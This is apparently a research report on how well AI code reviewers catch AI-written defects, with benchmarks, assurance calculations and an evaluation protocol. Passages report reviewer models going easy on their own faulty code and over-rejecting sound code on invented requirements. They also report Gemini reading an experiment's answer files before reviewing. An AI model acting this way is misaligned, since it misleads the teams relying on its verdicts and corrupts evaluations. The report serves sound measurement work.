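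The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Further training of one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none. On two of three datasets, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model recovered slightly more often from errors in its own reply. The blind spot is therefore probably much weaker in current coding agents that reason before they answer.

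The test also differs from a review because nobody asked the models to check anything, whereas a user who requests a review in the same session is already prompting the model to look again. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) uses prompts that are closer to review, in which a model rates the correctness of a code patch presented either neutrally or as its own previous reply. The weights, patch and rating scale stay the same, so a difference in ratings would come from the conversation.

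The other difference is that Tsui inserted the errors. In a separate test, Tsui showed models mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, presented as outside input. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The third premise predicts this result, but hard problems could also explain it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require showing the same mistakes to other models of similar ability.

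These results suggest that reviewing code in a new session should remove one obstacle, because the reviewer then receives the author's code as outside material. Tsui makes a similar suggestion about passing one agent's output to another. But a new session doesn't change the model's weights, so a mistake that comes from a false belief, such as Claude's about fuel reserves, would probably persist.

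### Reviewing in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested new sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 as both author and reviewer. It used the same 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts as Song's later experiment, with five planted errors in each. Claude reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways.

| Claude's review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
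| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, material only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The first version of the paper concluded that a review in a new session with only the material beat all three alternatives. The corrected version keeps that conclusion only for the comparison with a second review in the same session (adjusted p = 0.004). The advantage over a single same-session review isn't significant (p = 0.26), and the single same-session review found slightly more errors.

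The conclusion changed partly because Song excluded one of the three same-session runs. The script that created that run's result files contained 92% of the run's findings word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited output from Claude. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been significant. The remaining Claude records also lack raw output, so nobody can check them fully.

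Even the surviving result has other possible explanations. In the second same-session review, Claude was prompted to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. The reviews were also in different languages, Korean in the original session and mostly English in the new ones. This experiment therefore gives a team little reason to expect a new session to find more defects than one careful review in the old session, though the higher precision might mean fewer false alarms.

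### What the reviewer is told

*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four advantages that a reviewer can have over an author with the same weights. The reviewer can see several attempts that disagree, concentrate on checking one claim, look up or recompute a fact the author never checked, and follow checks developed from earlier failures. In most of these cases, the reviewer has information that the author lacked or didn't use.

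Zietsman uses this to argue against relying on model diversity. A reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether the code is consistent and fits what the reviewer learned in training, but not whether it does what the organization wanted. A reviewer from another company would lack the same information, however different its weights are. In the diagnosis example, a sentence stating the rule would probably have helped more than a fifth reviewer.

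An earlier experiment by Zietsman supports the argument, partly by accident. The comments in its five faulty functions originally stated the rules that the code broke, and Zietsman realized that Claude was just comparing the code with the comments. After he replaced them with neutral descriptions, Claude caught three of the bugs in all five reviews, a fourth in four reviews, and the fifth in none. The missed bug was in a function that used linear interpolation to estimate interest rates between two dates, where the market convention uses logarithms. All five reviews raised a different concern and accepted the formula. Tests that stated the expected behavior caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them with those bugs in mind.

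The argument is weaker in ordinary practice, where a reviewer often gets a description of the task. Checking code against a specification also reveals only the places where the code departs from it. If the library's written requirement never mentions the free first day, an author and a reviewer that both follow it will agree on the wrong fee, even if their models come from different companies.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* also cites a study of 2,880 scenarios that compared using different models with using different information. Several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. In that setting at least, new information helped more than having another model read the same information.

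But more information doesn't always help. In Song's experiment, Claude did worse in a new session when it was given the original request than when it wasn't, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The request was only the prompt that had produced the material, so many of the planted errors may not have contradicted it.

A reviewer can also use the author's working record. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 changes that three coding agents had written for 113 tasks. The reviewer always saw the code, and in some conditions also saw a record of the author's messages, commands and test results. The full record raised the average share of known problems the reviewer found from 23.0% to 25.9%, but helped in only four of six setups. Providing only the author's messages raised the share to 29.0%, and a summary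 linking the author's claims to evidence raised it to 30.4%.

In one case, the record helped the reviewer find an error. The author agent had written that its new code would still apply conversion rules that developers had registered, but the reviewer tested that claim and found that the code bypassed them. This is compatible with the advice to hide the author's conversation from the reviewer, because the reviewer read the record as someone else's work and its own earlier replies couldn't influence it. A team can therefore start a new session and still pass on the author's notes.

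### Who should do the second review?

Song's later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, added three outside models to the four Claude setups. Each outside model reviewed the same 30 pieces with and without the original request, which made ten setups and 900 sessions. Song then asked how many of the 150 planted errors would turn up in two reviews combined. Every reviewer in this comparison used the same prompt and had only the material to work from.

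| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews, a significant difference (adjusted p = 0.006), but GPT-5.4's greater skill as a reviewer could alone explain the gain. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison, and the mixed pair found only 4.1 points more than they did (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3), excluding one piece with a failed session.

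The size of the gain also depends on which sessions are paired. Claude's three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best of them. Still, every available mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any Claude pair (30.0% to 42.7%).

The overlap between reviews gives some evidence about the effect of shared weights. Song measured this overlap for two sessions by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found.

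| Pair of sessions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, both in new sessions | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 59.3% |
| Claude in a new session and Claude in the original session | 59.9% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Moving Claude to a new session made little difference to which errors it found, while changing the model made a larger difference. This suggests that the overlap in errors found comes from shared weights rather than a shared conversation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the outside model in the two cross-model rows had also seen the original request, and because overlap tends to fall when one reviewer finds more errors than the other.

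Two models' misses can overlap less and still not be independent. In the headline comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total only to 87, so all three models missed the same 63 errors.

Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, and they may not resemble the ones it makes by accident. The experiment can show which models complement each other on this material, but it barely tests the third premise.

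The results also differed by type of material. On the tutorials, all six outside setups had higher F1 scores (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four Claude setups (17.4% to 24.5%). On the code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1 of any setup (40.7%), the opposite of what we would expect if a different model made a better reviewer. Both patterns are tentative because there were only ten pieces of each type and no significance tests for these comparisons.

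GPT-5.4 may also have read the answer files. It ran in a tool that can read its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but Zietsman discovered that Gemini had read his experiment's specifications before answering, and he had to repeat its reviews.

Song also repeated the comparison on published results from another benchmark, in which older models had checked 649 faulty answers. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of errors found by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The data and models were very different from those in the main comparison, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the main one.

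### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

The opposing case grants that related models share some weaknesses, but holds that a difference in skill can easily outweigh them. For defects by author 1, the effect of replacing reviewer 1 with reviewer 2 is

$$R_{12} - R_{11} = (r_2 - r_1) + (s_{12} - s_{11})$$

The first bracket is the difference in general skill, and the second is the benefit of not sharing the author's model. The same-model gap is the second bracket averaged over the two authors. Caridad measured this gap at 8.9 points for Claude and GPT. If that figure is right and applies to another pair, an outside reviewer whose general recall is 15 points lower than that of the author's own model would have about six points lower recall on the author's defects.

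Several results fit this case. In Gao and colleagues' study, a larger Qwen model reviewed a smaller Qwen's code far better than a DeepSeek model did. In Song's study, a fresh session of Claude caught more of the planted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Xiang and colleagues found that review by the weaker GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs. They also cite earlier work on program repair in which the largest gains came from a stronger model repairing a weaker one's drafts.

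A defender of the original argument can fairly object that the strong relative's reputation comes from tests on other authors' mistakes. Its recall might be 75% in general but much lower on the mistakes it shares with this author, which are the ones that escape review. Choosing the more capable model by default doesn't answer this objection, but the outsider's general recall doesn't show how well it would catch these defects either. To choose between the two, a team should give both the same information in new sessions and compare their miss rates on defects this author made.

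## From a miss rate to the assurance an approval gives

A team that merges whatever its reviewer approves mainly wants to know how often an approved change is faulty. The miss rate is only part of the answer. A reviewer that misses many faults does little harm if the author rarely makes them, and a reviewer may have a low miss rate only because it rejects almost everything. The *assurance* an approval gives is how much the reviewer's approval lowers the probability that a change is faulty, and calculating it takes three rates.

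### How an approval changes the odds

Let *p* be the share of the author's changes that are faulty when they reach the reviewer, and *f* the false approval rate on those faulty changes. Let *t* be the true approval rate, the share of sound changes that the reviewer approves, which is one minus the false rejection rate. Of all the author's changes, a share *pf* is faulty and approved, and a share (1 − *p*)*t* is sound and approved. The probability that an approved change is faulty is therefore

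$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)\,t}$$

and the assurance is *p* minus this.

Suppose 200 of an author's 1,000 changes are faulty (*p* = 0.2), and the reviewer approves 90% of sound changes and 40% of faulty ones (*f* = 0.4). It approves 720 sound changes and 80 faulty ones, so approval lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to 10%, an assurance of 10 percentage points. If the team had measured *f* on an easier test set, such as a collection of mutants, it might have got 0.1. It would then expect 20 faulty changes among 740 approved, or 2.7%, when the real figure is 10%.

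The same calculation is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The last term, *t*/*f*, is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the reviewer is to approve a sound change than a faulty one. In the example it is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 9 to 1. If *f* were 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the odds would be 36 to 1. If the ratio is 1, an approval gives no information about whether the change is sound, however few defects the reviewer misses. If it is below 1, an approved change is more likely to be faulty than one nobody reviewed.

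*f* is measured per change, so a miss rate per defect must be converted before it can be used as *f*. The conversion depends on how the misses cluster. The three rates describe only a first review, because *p* and *f* both shift once the author has repaired a rejected change.

Tuning a reviewer to avoid false alarms at the expense of recall, as Trębacz and colleagues did, raises both *t* and *f*. If *t* rose from 90% to 97% and *f* from 40% to 55%, the share of approved changes that are faulty would rise from 10% to 12.4%, even though developers would probably like the reviewer better. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues built commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote on its own in the cloud, so about two-thirds got a clean review. Nobody can say how many of those were faulty without knowing *f*, and they warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

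### One reviewer, two authors

Suppose the team keeps the same reviewer but replaces its author model with a stronger one. The new model makes half as many faulty changes, but its faults are harder to spot.

| | Old author | New author |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are faulty (*p*) | 20% | 10% |
| Faulty changes approved (*f*) | 40% | 70% |
| Sound changes approved (*t*) | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 1.29 |
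| Approved changes that are faulty | 10% | 8% |
| Assurance | 10 points | 2 points |

Approved code is slightly safer than before, but the review now contributes very little to its safety. If the team kept using the old *f* of 40%, it would expect 4.7% of the new author's approved changes to be faulty.

Good evidence shows that *f* varies this much. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three fixed AI judges assessed patches from 35 versions of a coding agent, all written for the same 250 GitHub issues and graded by running tests. The judges' median false approval rates were 66%, 66% and 40%, but the first judge's rate ranged from 7.5% for one version to 95% for another. If every version had a *p* of 20% and this judge always approved 90% of sound patches (its median), between 2% and 21% of approved patches would be faulty, depending on which version wrote them.

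The false approval rate also rose with the author's capability, even after Li accounted for which issue a patch addressed. In a follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent on the same issues, the rank correlation between capability and false approval averaged 0.94. Bad tests could explain some of this, since a strong author's few failures are more likely to include good patches that a test wrongly rejected. Human review of the patches is still pending.

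The pattern isn't limited to code. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 mostly small, open models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. As authors got stronger, checkers rejected far fewer of their wrong answers but approved only slightly more of their right ones. Review therefore helped weak authors more. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank by 76%. Checkers also approved more of the right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, so a team that measures *t* on easy tasks will probably overestimate it for hard ones.

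It is tempting to reuse old error rates to estimate a new author's *p*. If the reviewer approves a share *q* of all changes, then *q* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*, which gives

$$p = \frac{t-q}{t-f}$$

Suppose the new version's *p* is 20%, its *f* has risen to 60%, and *t* is still 90%. The reviewer then approves 84% of its changes. With the old *f* of 40%, the formula gives a *p* of 12%, so the code looks much better than it is. Li tried this kind of correction on successive agent versions, using each old version's error rates for the new one. The error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 percentage points without the correction to 19.5 with it. Part of the increase comes from noise, which the correction magnifies when *t* and *f* are close together.

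### When the reviewer rejects sound code

A reviewer might approve only 5% of faulty changes, but also only 10% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 2, and at a *p* of 20%, 11% of the changes it approves would be faulty. Its approval would give slightly less assurance than that of the earlier reviewer, which approved 40% of faulty changes. It would also block 720 of the 800 sound changes.

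The review experiment in BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, shows how close real reviewers can come to this. Ten coding models each wrote 109 faulty implementations of requests drawn from real open-source projects. BOBA-Bench paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing who had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests, and returned a verdict of accept, reject or abstain.

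The reviewers were right only 53% of the time, but they erred in opposite directions. Seven lenient reviewers (four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3) accepted 77–95% of the faulty programs. The three GPT models were strict, and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The table gives approximate likelihood ratios for five of the reviewers, and how much assurance their approvals would give at a *p* of 20%.

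| Reviewer | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs approved | Likelihood ratio | Approved changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 92% | 1.20 | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 97% | 1.09 | 18.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 97% | 1.04 | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 59% | 1.07 | 19.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 42% | 1.03 | 19.5% |

GPT-6 Astra has the same false approval rate as the reviewer in the first example. That reviewer's approval cut the probability of a fault from 20% to 10%, but Astra's cuts it by only half a percentage point, because Astra also rejects most of the sound code.

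Running tests seldom helped the reviewers tell faulty programs from correct ones. They wrote working tests in 94–98% of reviews, but for every reviewer, the faulty program failed the tests and its correct twin passed them in at most 13% of pairs.

The experiment also helps distinguish a blind spot for a model's own faults from general leniency toward its own code. Each GPT model accepted 68–82% of its own faulty programs, compared with 37–52% of other authors'. Each also rejected only 14–34% of its own correct programs, compared with 45–61% of other authors'. Approval rates for faulty and correct programs were both about 30 points higher for the model's own code, so most of the difference in miss rates, which on its own would look like a severe blind spot, is leniency. One possible reason is that a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way when writing the code and when reviewing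 it, so it objects less to the result.

These figures also give rough estimates for real pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 16% of the benchmark's requests when writing code and, when reviewing, accepted 91% of its own faulty programs. Even if it approved all of its own sound code, 14.8% of the changes it approved would be faulty, an assurance of about one point. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 34% of requests. If Opus 5.5 accepted 75% of Opus 4.8's faulty programs, the average for other authors, at least 28% of the approved changes would be faulty, an assurance of at most six points. Review lowers the fault rate more for Opus 4.8's code, but that code, once approved, is still about twice as likely to be faulty as Opus 5.5's.

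The benchmark is a hard test, though. The code's authors had already tested it and submitted it as finished, so they had presumably fixed many of the easier faults. Some programs count as faulty because they broke something established by an earlier request, which the reviewer may have had no way of knowing about. Models also wrote the specifications, and no person has yet checked them systematically.

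Over-rejection also occurs on shorter, simpler tasks. Jin and Chen tested five older models on short functions, each in a correct and a buggy version. The table shows GPT-4o's results on HumanEval, one of their three benchmarks, under three prompts. The last two columns assume a *p* of 20%.

| The prompt asks for | Buggy functions approved | Correct functions rejected | Approved changes that are faulty | Rejected changes that are faulty |
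|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.8% | 48% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 0% | 58.5% | 0% | 30% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 0% | 73.2% | 0% | 25% |

GPT-4o's approvals were very strong evidence that a change was correct under every prompt, and strongest under the most demanding ones. But under those prompts, a rejected change was hardly more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. Other models' approvals and rejections were both weaker evidence. With the longest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B approved 30% of the buggy programs in another benchmark and 22.5% of the correct ones. Taken at face value, these rates mean its approval would raise the probability of a fault from 20% to 25%, but with only 40 programs of each kind, the true effect could easily be to lower it.

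Most of the wrong rejections disputed the code's correctness rather than its style. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations, and 48% alleged a logic flaw, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% invented a requirement, 13% alleged a boundary error, and 12% misread the specification.

The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the problem, because the explanation then can't inform the verdict. In Mahmud's hardware benchmark, moving the explanation ahead of the verdict raised three models' accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit's behavior after giving a verdict didn't help. But higher accuracy doesn't always mean more assurance. Tracing the circuit first lowered GPT-4.1's likelihood ratio from about 23 to 9, because the model missed more faulty modules.

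The harm from a false rejection depends on how the author responds. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told two agents that correct work had failed verification. About 98% of the resulting repairs left the work still passing, so the agents did much less damage than the reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, who rewrote the programs themselves. But the damage accumulates. In projects of 20 requests, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of reporting real failures.

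### Where approvals are worth more

The best reviewers of hardware modules do far better than any in BOBA-Bench. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a likelihood ratio of about 28 in Mahmud's tests. At a *p* of 20%, fewer than 1% of the modules it approved would be faulty. But the modules are short, and most of the faults came from a much weaker model than the reviewer. If stronger authors make subtler mistakes, as Li and Zhou and colleagues found, this alone could explain much of the contrast with BOBA-Bench, where authors and reviewers were equally capable.

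Reviewers also do well when they have a correct patch to compare against. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether an agent's patch would pass a project's tests. The model could read the tests and a known correct patch, but couldn't run the project's code. On 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches, it was right 87% of the time with ordinary prompting. Requiring it to write out its premises and trace each test before concluding raised this to 93%. A text comparison of the two patches, without a model, was right 73% of the time, so having the correct patch helped a lot, and a reviewer of new work doesn't have one.

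An accuracy figure isn't enough to calculate assurance. Opus was 93% accurate, with 14 errors in 200 verdicts. If those errors were evenly split between false approvals and false rejections, *f* would be 7% and the likelihood ratio about 13. If all 14 were false approvals, *f* would be 14% and the ratio about 7. At a *p* of 20%, 1.8% of approved changes would be faulty in the first case and 3.4% in the second.

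### Asking the same reviewer again

If a reviewer approves 40% of faulty changes, requiring two approvals from it would let 16% through if every faulty change had the same 40% chance of approval on each reading. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out what happens when that chance varies between changes.

Let α be the chance that the reviewer approves a particular faulty change on any one reading, and β the chance for a particular sound change. The averages of α and β are the familiar *f* and *t*. If separate readings of the same change are independent once its α or β is fixed, then after *k* approvals in a row

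$$P(\text{faulty} \mid k \text{ approvals}) = \frac{p\,E[\alpha^k]}{p\,E[\alpha^k] + (1-p)\,E[\beta^k]}$$

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the average of α² is at least the square of the average of α. A second reading therefore can't catch a larger share of the remaining faulty changes than the first caught of all the faulty changes, and it usually catches a smaller share.

The next table continues the first example, with *p* = 0.2, *f* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.9. In the first column of results, every faulty change has a 40% chance of approval. In the second and third, the reviewer always approves a quarter of the faulty changes and has a 20% chance of approving each of the rest, which also averages 40%. The reviewer rejects the same 10% of sound changes every time in the first two columns. In the third, it has a 10% chance of rejecting any sound change on each reading.

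| Approvals in a row | All faults equally hard | A quarter always missed | A quarter always missed, random false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 6.5% | 15.2% |

In the middle case, further approvals cannot bring the share of faulty changes below 6.5%, because the always-missed defects pass every time. Han calls this limit on reliability a blind-spot ceiling. In the last column, further approvals eventually raise the share of faulty changes, because each reading removes another tenth of the sound changes but none of the always-missed faulty ones. Another approval helps only if, among the changes that have survived so far, the reviewer is still more likely to approve a sound one than a faulty one.

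Two readings of each faulty change are enough to estimate how strongly the reviewer's verdicts are correlated. In the middle case, the reviewer approves 80 of the 200 faulty changes on the first reading and approves 56 of them on both. The correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{E[\alpha^2] - f^2}{f(1-f)} = \frac{0.28 - 0.16}{0.24} = 0.5$$

This is again phi, but computed between two readings by the same reviewer. It has to be estimated from the author's own faulty changes, since α would have a different spread across other defects.

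The correlation doesn't determine the ceiling. Suppose α instead varies smoothly across faulty changes (a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 0.6), so that the reviewer has some chance of catching each defect. The average is still 40% and the correlation still 0.5, so two readings of each change couldn't distinguish this case from the previous one. But after ten approvals, 3.0% of the remaining changes would be faulty instead of 6.5%, and the figure would keep falling with further approvals. Telling such cases apart can take many readings. In one of Han's simulations, the reviewer always approved a tenth of the faulty items, and in another it approved that tenth 97% of the time. The results were nearly indistinguishable after 5 readings of each item and clearly different after 50.

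Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, generated from models of the same kind. With 4,000 simulated items and a true correlation of 0.30, two readings gave an estimate of 0.27. This shows that the arithmetic works, but it doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way.

The limited evidence from real reviewers suggests that repeating a review helps less with verdicts than with open-ended comments. The models that Mahmud tested more than once nearly always gave the same verdict each time, while a second Claude session in Song's experiment found a few errors that the first had not listed. If the two-reading correlation for a team's own pair is high, Han advises the team to stop adding readings and spend the money on a different kind of check, such as another model family or tests that run the code.

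## How an organization can run the measurement

To estimate the same-model gap and the assurance for its own models, an organization needs a few hundred confirmed defects from each author model and a similar number of defect-free changes. It also needs a separate random sample of each author's changes to estimate how often they are faulty.

### What companies have published

AI laboratories and software companies mostly evaluate their own AI reviewers by how engineers respond to the comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. It gives no miss rate, and the 1% figure excludes wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

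OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a more careful method. A model lists the suggestions on each pull request, notes whether the company's bot or a person made them, and checks whether the merged code reflects them. But OpenHands calculates recall over the suggestions that authors adopted, so a defect nobody raised doesn't count against the bot. Adoption is also weak evidence that a defect was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, and points out that closing a comment thread, applying an edit and fixing the defect are different events.

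Trębacz and colleagues come closest to measuring a specific pair of author and reviewer. They compared the reviewer's recall on Codex-written and human-written code, and found that 46% of its comments on Codex's changes led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on people's changes. They acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measure of whether the reviewer keeps its advantage over the author, and rely on proxies like these.

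Two companies, including Anthropic, have replayed past incidents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It doesn't give the number of incidents, the rule for counting a catch, or the number of false alarms on harmless changes. It also attributes the faulty code to the company's engineers, whereas Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Automated review could catch a quite different share of the bugs in Claude's own code.

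OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar test at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog ran Codex on pull requests that had contributed to incidents, and asked the engineers who owned each incident whether the feedback would have made a difference. They said it would have in more than 10 cases, or about 22%. If that means 11 of 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 35%. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged the feedback. OpenAI doesn't report who wrote the code or how often Codex objected to harmless changes.

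Vendors also publish benchmarks with planted defects. Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, built one by injecting defects into 100 merged pull requests and reported that its own product beat Anthropic's by 12 F1 points.

### Step 1: Record what is under test

The team should record the author's and reviewer's model versions, effort settings, prompts, project instruction files and tools, and the repositories each model can read. Xiang and colleagues saved a fingerprint of every prompt, along with tool versions, timestamps and retries, which is a good standard to copy.

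The organization should record the model version from the provider's response, because the requested name doesn't show which version produced the response. Song recorded only the requested names. Stone had logged versions for the Claude models, but had to infer the others from the date and the team's policy of always using the latest model.

The team should also write down its main comparison, matching rule and method of analysis before the first review. Shen and colleagues filed their plan for Claude Opus 5.5 in a public registry, so readers can see which results came from planned tests and which they noticed afterwards.

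### Step 2: Collect faulty and sound changes

Both author models should attempt the same tasks, so that differences between their defects don't just reflect different tasks. The team keeps the changes that pass the project's normal tests but fail hidden ones. It can add reverted changes after confirming a fault in each, since teams also revert code when plans change.

Recent private code is best for the measurement because the model is less likely to have seen the fixes in training. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 saw only the issue text but reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the issue text. It had probably seen many of the fixes in training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to decide the verdict, compared with 46% in other reviews, though harder patches could also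 explain the difference.

Someone should recheck every label. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels, eight from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong". If they had checked only the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the label, every correction would have favored the reviewer.

Natural defects will include few of the rare, severe kinds, such as a missing permission check, so the team has to seed these. OpenAI faced the same problem with Auto-review, a model that approves or denies actions by Codex agents. OpenAI measured usability on real traffic, where Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated actions, but tested safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The team should keep results on seeded defects separate from results on natural ones.

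The correct changes should come from the same authors and tasks as the faulty ones and be about as long. Faulty changes are far more common in the test set than in ordinary work, so the organization must estimate the share of changes that are faulty (*p*) from a random sample of each author's output.

### Step 3: Run every reviewer on every change

Each candidate reviewer reads all the changes in new sessions, with the tools and settings it has in production. It must not have access to the hidden tests, the answer key or the project's later history. Shen and colleagues presented each patch as one anonymized commit and blocked all internet access except the connection to the model.

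The team should take particular care with the reviewer's effort setting, because a gap between its performance on model-written and human-written code may shrink or grow when the setting changes. Trębacz and colleagues found that when they reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its performance fell faster on model-written code. The team should also run the reviewers in mixed order over the same days, so that a change in a provider's service doesn't affect only one of them.

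Scoring a failed review as one with no findings can distort the counts. Song found that the original scoring had done this with 14 crashed, timed-out or unreadable sessions. Eight came from a single setup, which made that setup look worse than it was. Song excluded the failed sessions, but a team should count a failure according to what its own system does next. For example, if a change merges when its review times out, any defect in it should count as missed.

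Before trusting any comparison, the team can run one reviewer twice and analyze the two runs as if they came from different models. If this null test often shows a "significant" difference, the analysis is wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind.

### Step 4: Score without knowing who reviewed

Whoever matches comments to defects shouldn't know which model wrote the comment or the code, so the team needs to remove model names and formatting typical of a model, and shuffle the order. To check whether 27 false alarms had a real basis, Shen and colleagues mixed them with 27 rejections of patches that really were wrong, so that the scorers couldn't tell which were which. But both scorers were Claude models, as were all the reviewers, and no person checked their decisions. A team should have people score at least a random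 sample.

### An invented example, from counts to assurance

Suppose a team tests models X and Y as both author and reviewer. Each model has written 240 faulty changes, each containing one natural defect, and 200 sound changes. Both models review all 880 changes.

| Author | Reviewer | Defects found | Conditional miss rate (95% interval) | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
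| X | X | 114 | 52.5% (46–59%) | 108 (45.0%) | 184 (92%) |
| X | Y | 153 | 36.3% (30–42%) | 72 (30.0%) | 170 (85%) |
| Y | X | 147 | 38.8% (33–45%) | 84 (35.0%) | 176 (88%) |
| Y | Y | 138 | 42.5% (36–49%) | 90 (37.5%) | 174 (87%) |

The reviewers approved fewer faulty changes than they missed defects, because they rejected some changes over something other than the real fault.

Recall averages 62.5% for the two cross-model pairs and 52.5% for the two same-model pairs, a same-model gap of 10 points. Y is the better reviewer overall, by about 6 points. Switching the reviewer of X's code from X to Y therefore raises recall by 16 points, because Y is both a different model from the author and a better reviewer. Switching the reviewer of Y's code from Y to X raises recall by only 4 points, because X's weaker reviewing offsets part of the gain from using a different model.

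On average, the same-model reviewers approved 8.8 percentage points more of the faulty changes than the cross-model reviewers did, and 3 points more of the sound ones. Leniency toward all of a model's own code could therefore explain some of the gap on faulty changes, but it seems to be the smaller part.

To calculate assurance, the team thoroughly checks 300 random changes from each author before review and finds faults in 36 of X's (12%) and 54 of Y's (18%).

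| Author | Reviewer | Faulty before review | Faulty among approved | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 12% | 6.3% | 5.7 points |
| X | Y | 12% | 4.6% | 7.4 points |
| Y | X | 18% | 8.0% | 10.0 points |
| Y | Y | 18% | 8.6% | 9.4 points |

For every 1,000 changes by X, using Y as the reviewer instead of X would stop 18 more faulty changes and wrongly reject about 62 more sound ones. The assurance figures are less precise than they look, because the interval for X's 12% runs from 8.8% to 16.2%. That alone means the 6.3% in the first row could be anywhere from 4.5% to 8.6%.

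Shen and colleagues did the same final step with real reviews. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, Opus 5.5 at medium effort raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 90.9%.

### The logistic model

Besides coping with missing reviews, a regression can account for some defects being harder than others. Let $P_{ijd}$ be the probability that reviewer *j* reports defect *d*, written by author *i*. Then

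$$\log\frac{P_{ijd}}{1-P_{ijd}} = \mu + a_i + r_j + \gamma S_{ij} + u_d$$

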